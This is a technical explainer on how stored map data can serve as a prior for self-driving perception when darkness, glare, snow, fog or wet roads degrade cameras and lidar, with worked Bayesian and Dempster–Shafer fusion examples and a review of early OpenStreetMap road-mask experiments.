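# Map data as a prior for self-driving perception in poor light and bad weather

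## What darkness, shadow and snow do to sensors, and what a map can supply

A self-driving car locates the road using live data from cameras, usually lidar (a scanner that times the reflections of its laser pulses) and often radar. Many systems add a map prior, which is stored information about the place that the perception software uses as an expectation, before or alongside the live data. Bad light and bad weather degrade the live data but don't change the stored map. Whether the map helps depends on what the sensors miss and what the map contains.

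On a two-lane street at ten in the evening, with fresh snow on the road, more falling, and a ploughed bank along each kerb, a camera still captures the streetlamps, the oncoming headlights and the pools of lit snow beneath them. Between the pools the image is dark and grainy, and no lane markings are visible anywhere. Lidar works without the streetlamps and detects the house fronts, parked vans, snowbanks and snow-covered road surface. It also returns a cloud of false points just ahead of the bumper, where its pulses hit snowflakes, and it can't detect the lane markings either. Radar gives a coarse but nearly undisturbed picture of the oncoming car. A thermal camera, if the car has one, shows a woman about to step out between two vans. A good map shows the two lanes, the centre line and a pedestrian crossing forty metres ahead, all of which are under the snow, but it doesn't show the woman.

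### Cameras: too few photons, and the wrong edges

A camera counts photons, and the count in any pixel fluctuates by chance. If a pixel collects μ photons on average, this fluctuation, called shot noise, has a standard deviation of √μ. Even a perfect sensor therefore has a signal-to-noise ratio of at most μ/√μ = √μ (*Impact of Power Supply Noise on Image Sensor Performance in Automotive Applications*, 2020). *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography* (2021) gives roughly 1,000 photons per pixel for an ordinary photograph, 10 for moonlight and 1 for starlight, so the maximum ratios are about 32, 3 and 1.

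Lane finding depends more on the difference in brightness between paint and asphalt than on the brightness of either. If paint sends back twice as much light as asphalt, a pixel in a well-lit scene might collect 1,000 photons from paint and 500 from asphalt, a gap of 500 with noise of about 39. By moonlight the counts might be 10 and 5, a gap of 5 with noise of about 4, so the line almost disappears in any single pixel. Software can recover it by pooling neighbouring pixels, but this blurs thin lines. A city street is brighter than a moonlit field but unevenly lit. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) note in *IAF-Net*, a study of road detection at night, that the mixture of streetlamps, headlights, lit buildings and traffic signals leaves neighbouring parts of one image under very different light.

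Too much light also degrades camera images. Low sun or an oncoming headlight saturates part of the image, and no single exposure suits both the glare and the dark kerb beside it. A wet road makes this worse by reflecting the light. *OpenLKA* (2025), a dataset on lane-keeping systems in production cars, reports that sun reflections on the pavement can lead to erratic steering. It also describes a case in heavy rain and standing water where lane detection grew so weak that the car drifted more than a metre to the right.

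Shadows can contain edges that look like paint, even when the camera has plenty of light and a sharp picture. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) catalogues them. Guardrails and streetlights cast shadows shaped like lane lines. At some sun angles, a railing also projects bright stripes with the colour and geometry of real markings. With wires, a detector may mistake either the dark shadow or the lighter strip between two shadows for a line. A map could in principle settle such cases easily, because it has no marking where the false line appears.

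A single drop of water on the glass in front of the lens can disable a camera whatever its resolution, according to *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (Zhang, Carballo and colleagues, 2021). Snow that lands on the glass melts to slush and may refreeze into an opaque layer.

Snow on the road hides the lane markings. In *SnowyLane*, Gamerdinger, Wetzel and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in simulation, using rendered German rural roads. Two of three camera-based lane detectors fell from an accuracy of 0.92 in summer to 0.04 under full snow cover, and the third fell from 0.82 to 0.62. Training on snowy frames brought the first two back to between 0.74 and 0.85. With the paint buried, they were presumably inferring lanes from the shape of the road and its surroundings. This accuracy counts points that land within five pixels in the image, but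 steering needs positions in three dimensions, where none of the snow-trained detectors got above 0.32 at any level of snow cover.

Roadside posts worked better. German rules put them half a metre outside the edge marking and set the lane width at 3.5 metres, so software that has located the posts can calculate where the lane markings must be. If two posts are 8 metres apart across the road, the edge markings are 7 metres apart, which makes two lanes. Lidar-based versions of this method scored 0.67 and 0.74 in three dimensions under full snow cover. The method already uses a prior, though a weak one, because it relies on a national building standard rather than a map of the particular street.

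### Lidar: false echoes and missing ones

Lidar brings its own light, so night costs it very little; *All Weather Perception* (2016) reports excellent night performance. Precipitation is another matter. A pulse may meet snowflakes on its way out, and every flake sends back a small echo. Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2022), in *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection*, model the peak strength of the echo from object *j* roughly as

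$$P_j \propto \frac{\rho_j}{R_j^2}\cdot\frac{\theta_j}{\Theta}$$

where ρ is the object's reflectivity, R its distance, and θ/Θ the share of the beam that it intercepts. Distance does most of the harm. Put a parked car at 40 metres and a flake at 4 metres. The inverse square gives the flake a hundredfold advantage, so a flake that blocks 1% of the beam returns about as strong an echo as the car, if the two reflect equally well. The simulated lidar keeps only the strongest peak. When that peak comes from the flake, the scan gains a false point at 4 metres and loses the true one at 40. *DSOR* (2021), which presents a filter for such points, cites modelling in which they cluster near the sensor.

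In real snow the damage to car detection is smaller than this suggests. In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) found that snow made up on average about 9% of lidar points in recordings from Michigan and 7% in a Canadian dataset, and 28% in the worst frame. Yet five lidar detectors found cars better in heavier snow. The flakes did interfere with detection, since filtering them out raised average precision by 6.7% on the Michigan data, though hardly at all on the Canadian data. But cars in the snowier frames also returned more points, probably because a coat of snow scatters light back to the sensor where glossy paint would deflect it. Snow on the road still hides the lane lines.

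Fog scatters a lidar's light, which weakens the echoes from objects and adds false ones. Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026), in *Fog-FWL*, blew machine-made fog across a car park with vehicles 10 to 20 metres from the sensor. They recorded the complete light curve of each pulse, whereas a typical lidar outputs only the two or three strongest peaks. When fog had cut the vehicles' echoes to less than 40% of their clear-air strength, the true echo was among the three strongest peaks for only 34.9% of the rays. This rose to 65.8% when the echoes kept 40 to 70% of their strength. The percentages may not carry over to a fog bank on a motorway, because the test used patches of artificial fog, but false peaks should still crowd out true echoes there.

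Water on the road removes lidar echoes. Dry asphalt scatters a pulse in all directions, including back to the sensor. A thin film of water makes the road behave more like a mirror, so most of the pulse bounces onward and what returns can fall below the noise floor. Hahner and colleagues identify wet roads as the main cause of lost road-surface points in their data, and they show the effect on a real highway under 0.53 millimetres of water. Some pulses also bounce off the wet surface on their way to or from an object. This lengthens their path, and the sensor places the point below ground. In *All Weather Perception*, such points pulled a vehicle's estimate of the ground below the actual road.

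Lidar can normally pick out road markings because paint returns a brighter echo than asphalt, but snow does too. *UAV-based Intelligent Information Systems on Winter Road Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) compares lidar images of a highway exit and a roundabout in October and January. In the January images, snow covers part of the markings, but the snowbanks stand out well and show how wide the road is. The study suggests that one could work out where the lanes are from that width and the number of lanes. Even a crude map may hold the number of lanes.

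### When both sensors fail together

Darkness, low sun and shadow mostly affect the camera, and lidar can compensate. Fog, heavy snowfall, a wet road, ice on the sensor windows and, above all, buried road markings affect both sensors. Zhang and colleagues grade these effects from 0 (negligible) to 5 (false detections or outright failure), where 3 means errors up to 30% of the time.

| Sensor | Heavy rain | Fog | Snow | Strong light | Dirt on the window |
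|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 4 | 4 | 2 falling, 3 lying | 5 | 5 |
| Lidar | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Radar | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Thermal camera | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The snow column is open to dispute. *SARFusion* (Zhao, Zheng and Li, 2026) reports that simulated snow cut a camera-only object detector's score from 23.9 to 2.0 on a 100-point scale, but a lidar detector's only from 59.3 to 55.9. (Fog lowered the same lidar detector's score to 43.8.) These results nearly reverse the survey's ranking. The survey gives weight to snow whirled up by other cars, which can leave blank regions in a lidar scan ahead of and behind the vehicle, while the simulated results depend on how severely the designers chose to degrade each sensor's data. Neither ranking is a very reliable general rule.

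Production systems don't dependably detect when their view of the road has failed. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026) examined the status that lane-keeping systems display to the driver. The systems showed "not detected" in about 30% of seconds when something hid the markings and in 20% when the markings were clear. The share was 12% at night and 21% by day, a difference that was not statistically significant and that headlights on reflective paint might partly explain. A rule such as "use the map when the camera reports failure" would often not trigger.

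Radar and thermal cameras are the obvious alternatives to a map. Figures collected by Zhang and colleagues show that 77 GHz radar loses about 10 decibels per kilometre in heavy rain, while lidar loses about 35 in comparable visibility. Over the 200-metre round trip to a car 100 metres away, the radar echo keeps about 63% of its strength and the lidar echo about 20%. But radar's picture is coarse, and flat paint reflects almost nothing back to it. Thermal cameras register heat, so they detect pedestrians much better than lane lines at the same temperature as the road. Adding sensors doesn't always improve results. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, added a camera to two detectors that already combined lidar and radar, and tested them on real recordings. The camera helped when its image was clear. When snow, rain or fog obscured the whole image, one detector's average precision for cars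 fell from 59.0 to 55.6, and the other's from 38.8 to 25.4 or 30.8, depending on the training method. They then trained the network explicitly to estimate how reliable each pixel is and to give unreliable pixels less weight. On fully obscured images, this only restored the scores to about their level without a camera (59.0 and 38.4), but on partly obscured images it brought a real gain. A network that had to learn the weighting without such guidance did worse than one with no weighting. A map is another input that needs to be weighted correctly.

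### What the layers of a map contain

The simplest layer is the standard-definition (SD) navigation map, such as OpenStreetMap. It stores roads mostly as centre lines and records how they connect at junctions, often with the road class, permitted direction and number of lanes. It costs little or nothing and covers most of the world's streets. It omits kerbs and lane lines, and its positions can be off by metres, so a centre line may run through the wrong lane. On the snowy street, it would show that the road bends left and has two lanes, but not where either lane begins.

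A high-definition (HD) map records the positions of lanes, road boundaries, crossings and usually signs to within centimetres or decimetres. Companies make these maps by driving survey vehicles with lidar, cameras and precise satellite positioning along every street, and keeping the maps up to date is among the hardest parts of the work. Global accuracy is how well a line's stored position matches its true place on the Earth, and with good satellite reception the error can stay under 3 centimetres. Local accuracy is how well the lines are positioned relative to each other. In a 500-metre tunnel, where the survey vehicle loses reception, the global error can grow to as much as 2.5 metres while neighbouring lane lines keep their correct spacing.

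A satellite prior is an overhead photograph of the street, stored in advance and cropped around the car's position. Such photographs exist for nearly everywhere and show kerbs, markings and the outline of junctions, but only as pixels, so a network has to interpret them. Trees and bridges hide parts of the road, and shadows darken others. *Driver2Map* (2026) feeds a network both an SD map and a satellite image. In two night scenes where headlight glare and darkness had ruined the camera view, the SD map supplied the road's layout and the photograph supplied its geometry from above, which let the system recover most of the lane-level structure. But thin dividers that run close together, short lane segments near junctions and sharply curving road edges came out incomplete, displaced or merged with their neighbours. Those details may be faint in the SD map and obscured in the photograph, and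 the car's cameras can't supply them.

A car fleet can also store results from earlier drives, such as the lane lines its software detected in clear daylight or the network's intermediate features for that location. This takes little extra effort because the cars produce the data as they drive, and the network can use it as is. However, a car must have already driven the street in decent conditions, and the stored data includes any mistakes the software made then.

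All four layers describe lasting structure, such as the course of the road, its edges and its painted crossings. They don't show the pedestrians, parked vans or snowbanks that are there now. A satellite photograph does show cars, but only those present on the day it was taken. Snowbanks also change where a car can drive. If one covers the outer metre of a 3.5-metre lane, the map still places the kerb correctly but shows too wide a drivable lane, and only a live sensor can detect that. Lasting structure changes too, though more slowly, so every map goes out of date. A prior can therefore make up for road markings that the sensors can't see, but not for a pedestrian they can't see.

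### How map and sensors meet, and how researchers keep score

Most current systems combine these different inputs on a bird's-eye-view (BEV) grid, which divides the ground around the car into cells as seen from above. A grid 60 metres long and 30 metres wide has 7,200 half-metre cells, and each cell holds a list of numbers that represent what the inputs indicate about that patch of ground. Software can assign lidar points to cells directly because each point has a measured position. Camera features first need a depth estimate, and in a dark or foggy image a poor estimate can put a lane line in the wrong cell. A map is easy to add because software can draw its lines or photograph onto the same grid, and a neural network then processes the layers together.

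To draw the map in the right cells, the car needs localisation, the estimate of its position and heading on the map. If the estimated position is 30 centimetres too far left, every kerb and lane line is drawn 30 centimetres too far right. A heading error of one degree shifts a crossing 40 metres ahead by 70 centimetres to the side. Bad weather can also disrupt localisation. *On the Importance of Quantifying Visibility for Autonomous Vehicles under Extreme Precipitation* (2022) finds that lidar localisation is robust to significant snowfall but liable to fail in extreme storms.

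One common output is a road mask, which marks each pixel or cell as road or not road. The usual measure for it is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (how much of what the system marked is road) and recall (how much of the road it marked):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose 1,000 cells are road and the system marks 900 cells as road, 810 of them correctly. Precision is then 0.90, recall 0.81 and F1 0.85. Wang and colleagues report MaxF, the highest F1 across all cut-offs on the predicted probabilities. Their most useful component, which shifts weight from the camera image to depth measurements as the scene gets darker, raised MaxF by 0.70 percentage points. Gains of that size are common in this field.

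The other common task is online map construction, which means predicting the lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings around the car from live data, with or without a prior. On the snowy street, a perfect answer would be a centre line, two road edges and the outline of one crossing, each as a chain of points in metres. The usual score is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100. A predicted line counts as correct if it lies within a set distance of the real one, such as 0.5, 1 or 1.5 metres. For each type of element and each distance, average precision summarises how precision changes as the system accepts less confident predictions, and mAP is the mean of the results. If the street has one divider and the system predicts it 0.8 metres off, with no false lines, it scores 0 at 0.5 metres and 100 at both 1 and 1.5 metres, which averages 67. Object detection studies,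 such as that of Zhao and colleagues, also report mAP, but they use it to score boxes around cars and pedestrians, so the two kinds of mAP are not comparable.

F1 and mAP can also give very different scores for the same error. If the mask of a 7-metre-wide road sits 0.7 metres too far to the right, its F1 is still 0.90, but both road edges fall outside the half-metre threshold used for mAP. A car that kept close to the predicted right edge would have its wheels in the snowbank.

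## The theory of combining a map with sensor readings

The map gives a probability of 0.9 that a half-metre cell on the snowy street, just inside the mapped right-hand kerb line, is road. The camera adds a reading for or against, and Bayes' rule is the standard way to update the probability with that evidence. Roboticists have applied the rule to grids since 1989, when Alberto Elfes introduced the occupancy grid, in which each cell stores the probability that something solid stands there. In *Occupancy Grids*, Elfes (2013) derives the update for cells that are either occupied or empty, and the same algebra works for road and not road.

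### One cell, one map, one camera

Write R for road, N for not road and z for the camera's reading. Bayes' rule gives a probability for each possibility:

$$P(R\mid z)=\frac{p(z\mid R)\,P(R)}{p(z)},\qquad P(N\mid z)=\frac{p(z\mid N)\,P(N)}{p(z)}$$

The term p(z), the overall probability of getting that reading, is awkward to calculate. It is the same in both formulas, so dividing the first by the second removes it:

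$$\underbrace{\frac{P(R\mid z)}{P(N\mid z)}}_{\text{posterior odds}}=\underbrace{\frac{P(R)}{P(N)}}_{\text{prior odds}}\times\underbrace{\frac{p(z\mid R)}{p(z\mid N)}}_{\text{likelihood ratio}}$$

Odds are the probability of road divided by the probability of not road, so the map's probability of 0.9 becomes odds of 0.9/0.1 = 9. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the camera gives this reading on road than on other ground.

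Suppose that in clear weather the camera software classifies 20 out of 21 cells correctly, whether they are road or not. A reading of "road" then has a likelihood ratio of 20, and a reading of "not road" has a ratio of 1/20. In snow the software gets 6 out of 11 right, slightly better than chance, and the ratios become 1.2 and 1/1.2. The probability of road is then as follows.

| | Clear camera | Snow-blinded camera |
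|---|---|---|
| No map (prior 0.5), reading for road | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Map at 0.9, reading for road | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Map at 0.9, reading against road | 0.31 | 0.88 |

When the cell is road, the map adds 4 percentage points to the probability of road in clear weather and 37 in snow. Suppose instead that the city has widened the pavement since the survey, so the map is wrong and the camera's reading is against road. In clear weather, that reading cuts the odds of road from 9 to 0.45, and the software stops treating the cell as road. In snow, the odds fall only to 7.5, and the probability stays close to 0.90. The map is therefore most valuable when sensing is weak, which is also when the camera is least able to correct the map's errors.

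The effect is starker when the software has to classify each cell as road or not road. Suppose the map gives a probability of 0.9 for each of 1,000 cells, 900 of them really are road, and the software marks a cell as road when the posterior exceeds one half. In clear weather the camera's reading determines every classification, so the software makes the same errors as the camera, about 48. In snow the map determines every classification, so the software makes the map's 100 errors. The camera alone would get about 455 cells wrong in snow, so the map is still very useful. But of the 100 cells that have changed since the survey, the software catches about 95 in clear weather and none in snow.

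Over-reliance on the map means giving it more weight than its odds justify. Following the map in snow isn't over-reliance in this example, because 0.88 is the right answer given the evidence.

Software usually works with the logarithm of the odds, which turns the multiplication into addition. *OHM* (2022), a program that builds such maps on graphics processors, adds the log of the likelihood ratio to a cell's running total with every measurement. On this scale the map contributes 2.20, a reading in clear weather 3.00 and a reading in snow 0.18. One clear-weather reading against road outweighs the map, while in snow it takes 13. At ten frames a second the car would collect 13 readings in 1.3 seconds, but they would be enough only if the errors in each frame were independent. In practice the same snow lies on the same cell in every frame, so later frames add little new information.

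It makes no difference whether the software treats the map as a starting point or as one more sensor. Elfes allows both. For two independent sources that give probabilities P₁ and P₂, starting from even odds, the formula is

$$P=\frac{P_1P_2}{P_1P_2+(1-P_1)(1-P_2)}$$

and 0.9 from the map with 0.95 from the camera again gives 0.99. Simply averaging the two road masks would give 0.93, less than the camera gives alone, even though the sources agree.

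### What the map's 0.9 has to mean

The accuracy of the combined estimate depends on how well calibrated the map's probabilities are. A probability is calibrated if it matches how often the thing turns out to be true, so nine in ten of the cells to which the map gives 0.9 should be road. An overconfident map can outweigh even a good camera. Suppose a mapping company gives 0.99 to cells that are road only 90% of the time. The prior odds are then 99 instead of 9. A clear reading against road that divides the odds by 20 lowers them to 4.95, or a probability of 0.83, when the correct probability is 0.31.

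The probability given to a mapped road cell should also account for localisation error. *Managing Localization Uncertainty to Handle Semantic Lane Information from Geo-Referenced Maps* (Yu, Cherfaoui and colleagues, 2020) works out how uncertainty about the car's position and heading spreads over the grid. For a cell half a metre inside the mapped road edge, with typical errors of 30 centimetres sideways and one degree in heading, the chance that the cell is really on the road side of the mapped edge is about 0.95 beside the car. Forty metres ahead, it is about 0.74 because the heading error matters much more, although the map is just as accurate there. A probability of 0.9 for every mapped road cell is therefore too high near distant edges. The paper assumes an error-free map, so a real prior would have to be weaker still.

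Elfes treats each cell separately because estimating them all together is infeasible. With 7,200 cells, there are 2 to the power of 7,200 possible combinations of road and not road. But *Robotic Mapping with Polygonal Random Fields* (2012) calls the assumption that cells are independent "clearly incorrect", since a cell next to an occupied one is much more likely to be occupied too. With a laser rangefinder, the error hardly shows because many accurate measurements outweigh it. With sonar, which provides much poorer data, the resulting map lacked several walls.

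Map errors also come in strips and patches. When a city moves a kerb, for example, it moves it along the whole block. Software could therefore pool the weak snowy readings from a 40-metre strip of 80 cells and judge the strip as a whole. On average, about 44 readings would indicate that the strip is not road and 36 that it is, which would lower the map's probability of road from 0.9 to roughly 0.7 for the whole strip. This would restore some of the camera's lost ability to correct the map. It only works if the camera's errors differ from cell to cell, and an even layer of snow may well cause the same error in all of them.

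### A camera that stays confident

Bayes' rule requires a likelihood ratio that reflects the camera's current reliability. Suppose snow has cut the true ratio to 1.2, but the network's confidence scores have not dropped, so the software still uses 20. On a cell that really is road, the camera wrongly reports no road 5 times out of 11. Each time, the software calculates the probability of road as 0.31 instead of 0.88 and rejects the map, which is correct. If the software instead uses 1.2 on a clear day, it keeps an old kerb line that the camera could have corrected.

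Networks do show overconfidence on degraded images, though not uniformly. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026), a study of image classifiers, notes that modern networks can be overconfident and that corrupted images can make this more visible. *Rethinking Semi-supervised Segmentation Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested two networks that label every pixel of a street scene, using Cityscapes images with increasing fog and rain. Calibration worsened in fog, though less than accuracy did, and stayed fairly stable in rain. UniMatchV2, the more accurate of the two networks, sometimes showed no uncertainty where it was wrong. This is a problem for fusion with a map, because the map should take over at those pixels.

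A network's confidence can be adjusted after training. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) tested such adjustments on Cityscapes images with added noise, blur, brightness changes, compression and fog. Pooling the outputs of several networks reduced some calibration errors but did not reliably correct them. These artificial corruptions only approximate real weather. *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) offers a better test, with 4,006 real images split equally between fog, night, rain and snow. Each comes with a picture of the same scene in normal conditions and a mask separating clear regions from uncertain ones, so researchers can check whether a network's confidence drops in the uncertain regions.

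Even a calibrated network can distort the calculation, because it normally outputs a probability of road, not a likelihood ratio. That probability already includes a prior learned from the training data. *Confidence-rich grid mapping* (2020) sets out the usual update, which has a separate term for removing the prior from each reading. Suppose 80% of the training cells at this position in front of the car were road. A network that can detect nothing through the snow should then output 0.8. Dividing its odds of 4 by the training odds of 4 gives a likelihood ratio of 1, so the reading adds no evidence and the map's 0.9 should stand. If the software uses the 0.8 as a reading, it multiplies the map's odds of 9 by 4 and raises the probability of road to 0.97 on the basis of a white image.

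### Counting the same mistake twice

Multiplying likelihood ratios also assumes that the sources' errors are independent. This is fairly reasonable for a map from a survey vehicle and a reading from today's camera, but less so for a prior that the fleet has stored from its own earlier drives.

Camera software may mistake a strip of pale concrete beside the road for road. After three drives in good weather, the stored odds that the strip is road are 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000, a probability of 0.9999. But if the software makes this mistake every time, the three readings should count as one, giving odds of 20, a probability of 0.95. A fourth drive repeats the mistake and raises the stored odds to 160,000. The agreement between prior and camera looks like confirmation, and nothing in the arithmetic shows that both come from the same fault. If the company then fixes the software, it takes five clear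 readings against road to bring the cell's probability below one half, or 66 readings in snow.

### Putting belief on "unknown"

A probability of 0.5 can mean that no sensor has measured the cell, or that two good sensors disagree about it. Dempster–Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, distinguishes these cases. It distributes a total belief mass of 1 over sets of possible answers. For a cell in a road mask, the sets are "road", "not road", and a set containing both, which means "unknown". An unmeasured cell has all its mass on "unknown".

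*Map-aided Fusion Using Evidential Grids for Mobile Perception in Urban Environment* (Kurdej, Moras and colleagues, 2012) uses this theory to combine lidar with a map of buildings and the road surface in Paris. Each grid cell has five possible states: free space, mapped building, unmapped structure, stopped object and moving object. In a cell on the mapped road, the map places a mass β on the set "free, stopped object or moving object" and the remaining 1 − β on unknown. The map is therefore evidence against buildings and other fixed structures in that cell, but it doesn't indicate whether the cell is free or contains a stopped or moving object.

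This is more useful than it sounds. When lidar detects something solid, it can't by itself tell a van from a wall. Say it puts 0.8 on "occupied", meaning any of the four solid states, and 0.2 on unknown, and let β be 0.9. To combine two sources, the theory multiplies their masses and gives each product to whatever the two sets have in common. "Occupied" and "mapped road" have stopped and moving objects in common, so this pair receives 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The map has turned "something solid" into "probably a vehicle or a person". (The 0.8 is the lidar value that Kurdej, Moras and colleagues (2014), in *Enhancing Mobile Object Classification Using Geo-referenced Maps and Evidential Grids*, used in a follow-up on about nine kilometres of Paris streets.)

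The mass of 1 − β is a discount on the map. To discount a source by a rate α, one multiplies all its masses by 1 − α and adds α to the mass of unknown. According to the 2012 paper, β should cover the map's age, simplified outlines, the rounding of shapes to half-metre cells and, optionally, localisation error. The paper recommends that the map's provider ideally supply β, but the team set it by hand.

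The method also discounted its stored grid, because old observations become outdated. The mass assigned to free space and vehicles decayed quickly, while the mass assigned to buildings decayed slowly. In the one scene shown in detail, a parked bus stayed in the grid while a passing car hid it from the lidar.

Discounting does not prevent double counting. If two earlier drives each put 0.8 on road because of the same strip of concrete, the ordinary combination gives 0.96. Denœux (2007), in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions*, proposes a "cautious" rule for sources whose evidence may overlap. Under this rule, combining a source with an exact copy of itself changes nothing, so the result stays at 0.8. However, the rule may give too little weight to two drives that really were independent.

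### Conflict as a signal

The example of the widened pavement shows what the theory adds to Bayes' rule. Berlenko and Krinkin (2026), in *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule*, give a way to translate probabilities into masses: find the masses that reproduce the original probability when one splits "unknown" evenly between the two answers. The map's 0.9 becomes 0.8 on road and 0.2 on unknown. A clear camera's reading against road becomes 0.905 on not road and 0.095 on unknown. There are four products:

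| | Camera: not road (0.905) | Camera: unknown (0.095) |
|---|---|---|
| Map: road (0.8) | conflict, 0.724 | road, 0.076 |
| Map: unknown (0.2) | not road, 0.181 | unknown, 0.019 |

Road and not road can't both be true, so Dempster's combination rule discards the product in the first cell, usually called K, and divides the other three by 1 − K = 0.276 so that they add up to 1. This leaves 0.276 on road, 0.655 on not road and 0.069 on unknown. Splitting the unknown part evenly gives a probability of 0.31 for road, the same as Bayes' rule gave. The new information is K, which measures the conflict between the map and the camera. A value of 0.72 is a strong hint that the street has changed, the car has misjudged its position or the camera is at fault, but it doesn't show which.

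With the snow-blinded camera, the reading against road has a mass of only 0.091, so K falls to 0.8 × 0.091 = 0.07. The map is just as wrong as before, but K now gives almost no warning of it. Conflict can reveal a bad map only when the live sensor is good enough to contradict it, so the theory has the same problem as Bayes' rule.

Discounting the map more heavily in snow lowers the probability of road whether the map is right or wrong. A discount of 0.5 would lower it from 0.88 to 0.66 where the map is wrong and the camera's reading contradicts it, but also from 0.91 to 0.73 where the map is right and the camera agrees. Only better knowledge of the map, such as the date of its last survey, improves one case without worsening the other.

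The mass assigned to "unknown" cannot be used to detect conflict between sources. In the example, it fell from 0.2 to 0.069 when two sources contradicted each other. Berlenko and Krinkin prove that under Dempster's rule it shrinks with every informative reading, whatever that reading indicates.

Kurdej and colleagues did use conflict, but to detect moving objects. Their system discards the conflict between map and scan through Dempster's rule, as above, and keeps the conflict between the previous grid and the new scan. When a free cell becomes occupied, something has arrived, and the system moves the conflicting mass to "moving object". When an occupied cell becomes free, something has left, and the mass goes to "unknown". A counter then shifts mass from "moving" to "stopped" for as long as the object stays put. The same idea could flag an outdated map, but the team assumed an accurate one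 and left map errors to future work. Their evidence is also thin, consisting of a scene in which the grid separated a parked bus from moving cars, without any accuracy figures.

Earlier studies reported that such belief grids were more accurate than Bayesian ones. Berlenko and Krinkin suspect that unequal settings caused at least part of this advantage. In their simulation with three robots, belief functions first gave 12% sharper boundaries between free and occupied space than Bayes' rule. After they translated the sensor settings so that a single reading meant the same in both methods, the boundaries from belief functions were 22% less sharp. Most differences were tiny, and planned routes worked equally well with both methods. In the single-robot simulation, a different translation reversed the direction of the difference. These were indoor tests with lidar and two possible states per cell.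 They give little reason to expect better road masks from belief functions, but they did not evaluate what a car might gain from an explicit measure of conflict or ignorance.

### Zadeh's objection

Dempster's rule discards the conflict between sources, a step that has been disputed since Lotfi Zadeh, a computer scientist at Berkeley, criticized it. Cohen (2013), in *A Framework for Non-Monotonic Reasoning About Probabilistic Assumptions*, retells Zadeh's example of two analysts identifying a place. One assigns 0.99 to a field and 0.01 to a forest. The other assigns 0.99 to a building and 0.01 to a forest. They overlap only on the forest, with a product of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dividing this by 1 − K, which is also 0.0001, makes the forest certain, although both analysts thought it very unlikely.

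Combining a road map with a camera can produce the same absurd result. If the map assigns a cell 0.99 for lane and 0.01 for cycle path, and the camera assigns it 0.99 for pavement and 0.01 for cycle path, the rule classifies the cell as cycle path with complete certainty.

Shafer replied that the answer is correct if both sources are perfectly reliable. The first analyst has ruled out a building and the second a field, so only the forest remains. Bayes' rule gives the same result when the numbers are entered as likelihoods. On this view, the mistake was to assign no weight to "unknown". Discounting the first analyst by 1% and the second by 2% gives the field 0.656, the building 0.325 and the forest 0.013. R Project's *Zadeh Example*, a tutorial for a statistics package, cites a similar defence by Rolf Haenni, who attributed the strange result to how Zadeh had modelled the situation. *DSmT*,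 which promotes a rival set of rules, objects that Haenni solved a modified problem and left the original unsolved.

Another solution is to change the combination rule. Ronald Yager's version, which Kurdej and colleagues adapted, assigns conflicting belief to "unknown" instead of discarding it. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* applies it to a milder form of the example, with 0.9 and 0.1 in place of 0.99 and 0.01. Dempster's rule still makes the minority option certain, whereas Yager's puts 0.99 on "unknown". For a car, Yager's rule fails more safely, because a planner can slow down for an unknown cell.

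Zadeh and Ralescu (2013), in *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, went further and argued that two sources are combinable only if they never contradict each other in some common set of cases. By that test, the map can be combined with the snow-blinded camera, since each leaves enough mass on "unknown" to accommodate the other. It can't be combined with the clear camera, because the camera's 0.095 on "unknown" is too small to accommodate the map's 0.8 on "road". *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2013) answers that the restriction disappears if one reads each mass as conditional on its source.

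Shafer's reply holds for the road mask, where both sources leave some mass on "unknown" and the result matched Bayes' rule. Cohen's complaint is harder to dismiss, because discounts of 1% and 2% in the example of the analysts were enough to make the field twice as likely as the building, and nobody can estimate a map's reliability that finely. Shafer also requires the discount to be set without looking at what the sources report. This rules out the most natural response to the widened pavement, trusting the map less after a camera with a clear view has contradicted it along the whole block. Cohen proposed adding a second layer of reasoning on top of the theory, which treats each source's reliability as an assumption and revises it when the conflict becomes large.

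## Early experiments with road masks drawn from street maps

In the 2010s, several research groups drew the road from a street map into the camera image as a road mask, then merged the mask pixel by pixel with evidence from the sensors. Zheng, Izzat and Hansen (2019) give a detailed example in *Exploring OpenStreetMap Availability for Driving Environment Understanding*. They tested on KITTI, a dataset recorded around Karlsruhe, Germany, by a car with cameras and lidar. Their methods are now outdated. Their F1 scores stayed below 0.90, while the best scores on KITTI's public leaderboard, *Road/Lane Detection Evaluation 2013*, had reached about 0.97 by October 2026. But they scored each mask separately, which makes the map's contribution easier to judge than in later networks that learn how to combine their inputs.

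### Drawing the map into the driver's view

Volunteers supply OpenStreetMap's data, so nobody guarantees its accuracy. For each KITTI image, Zheng and colleagues downloaded the surrounding area from OpenStreetMap and turned it into a 3D model with the program OSM2World. They placed a virtual camera at the car's recorded GPS position, pointed it in the direction of travel and removed everything except the roads. The result was a two-colour picture of where the road should appear in the real photograph.

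The drawn road continues behind trees and buildings that block the real camera's view. The hidden part shows where the road goes next, but it counts as an error when the ground-truth label contains only visible road. The bigger problem was alignment. In one example, a GPS error shifted the mask to one side of the real road, and a map error made the mask the wrong width.

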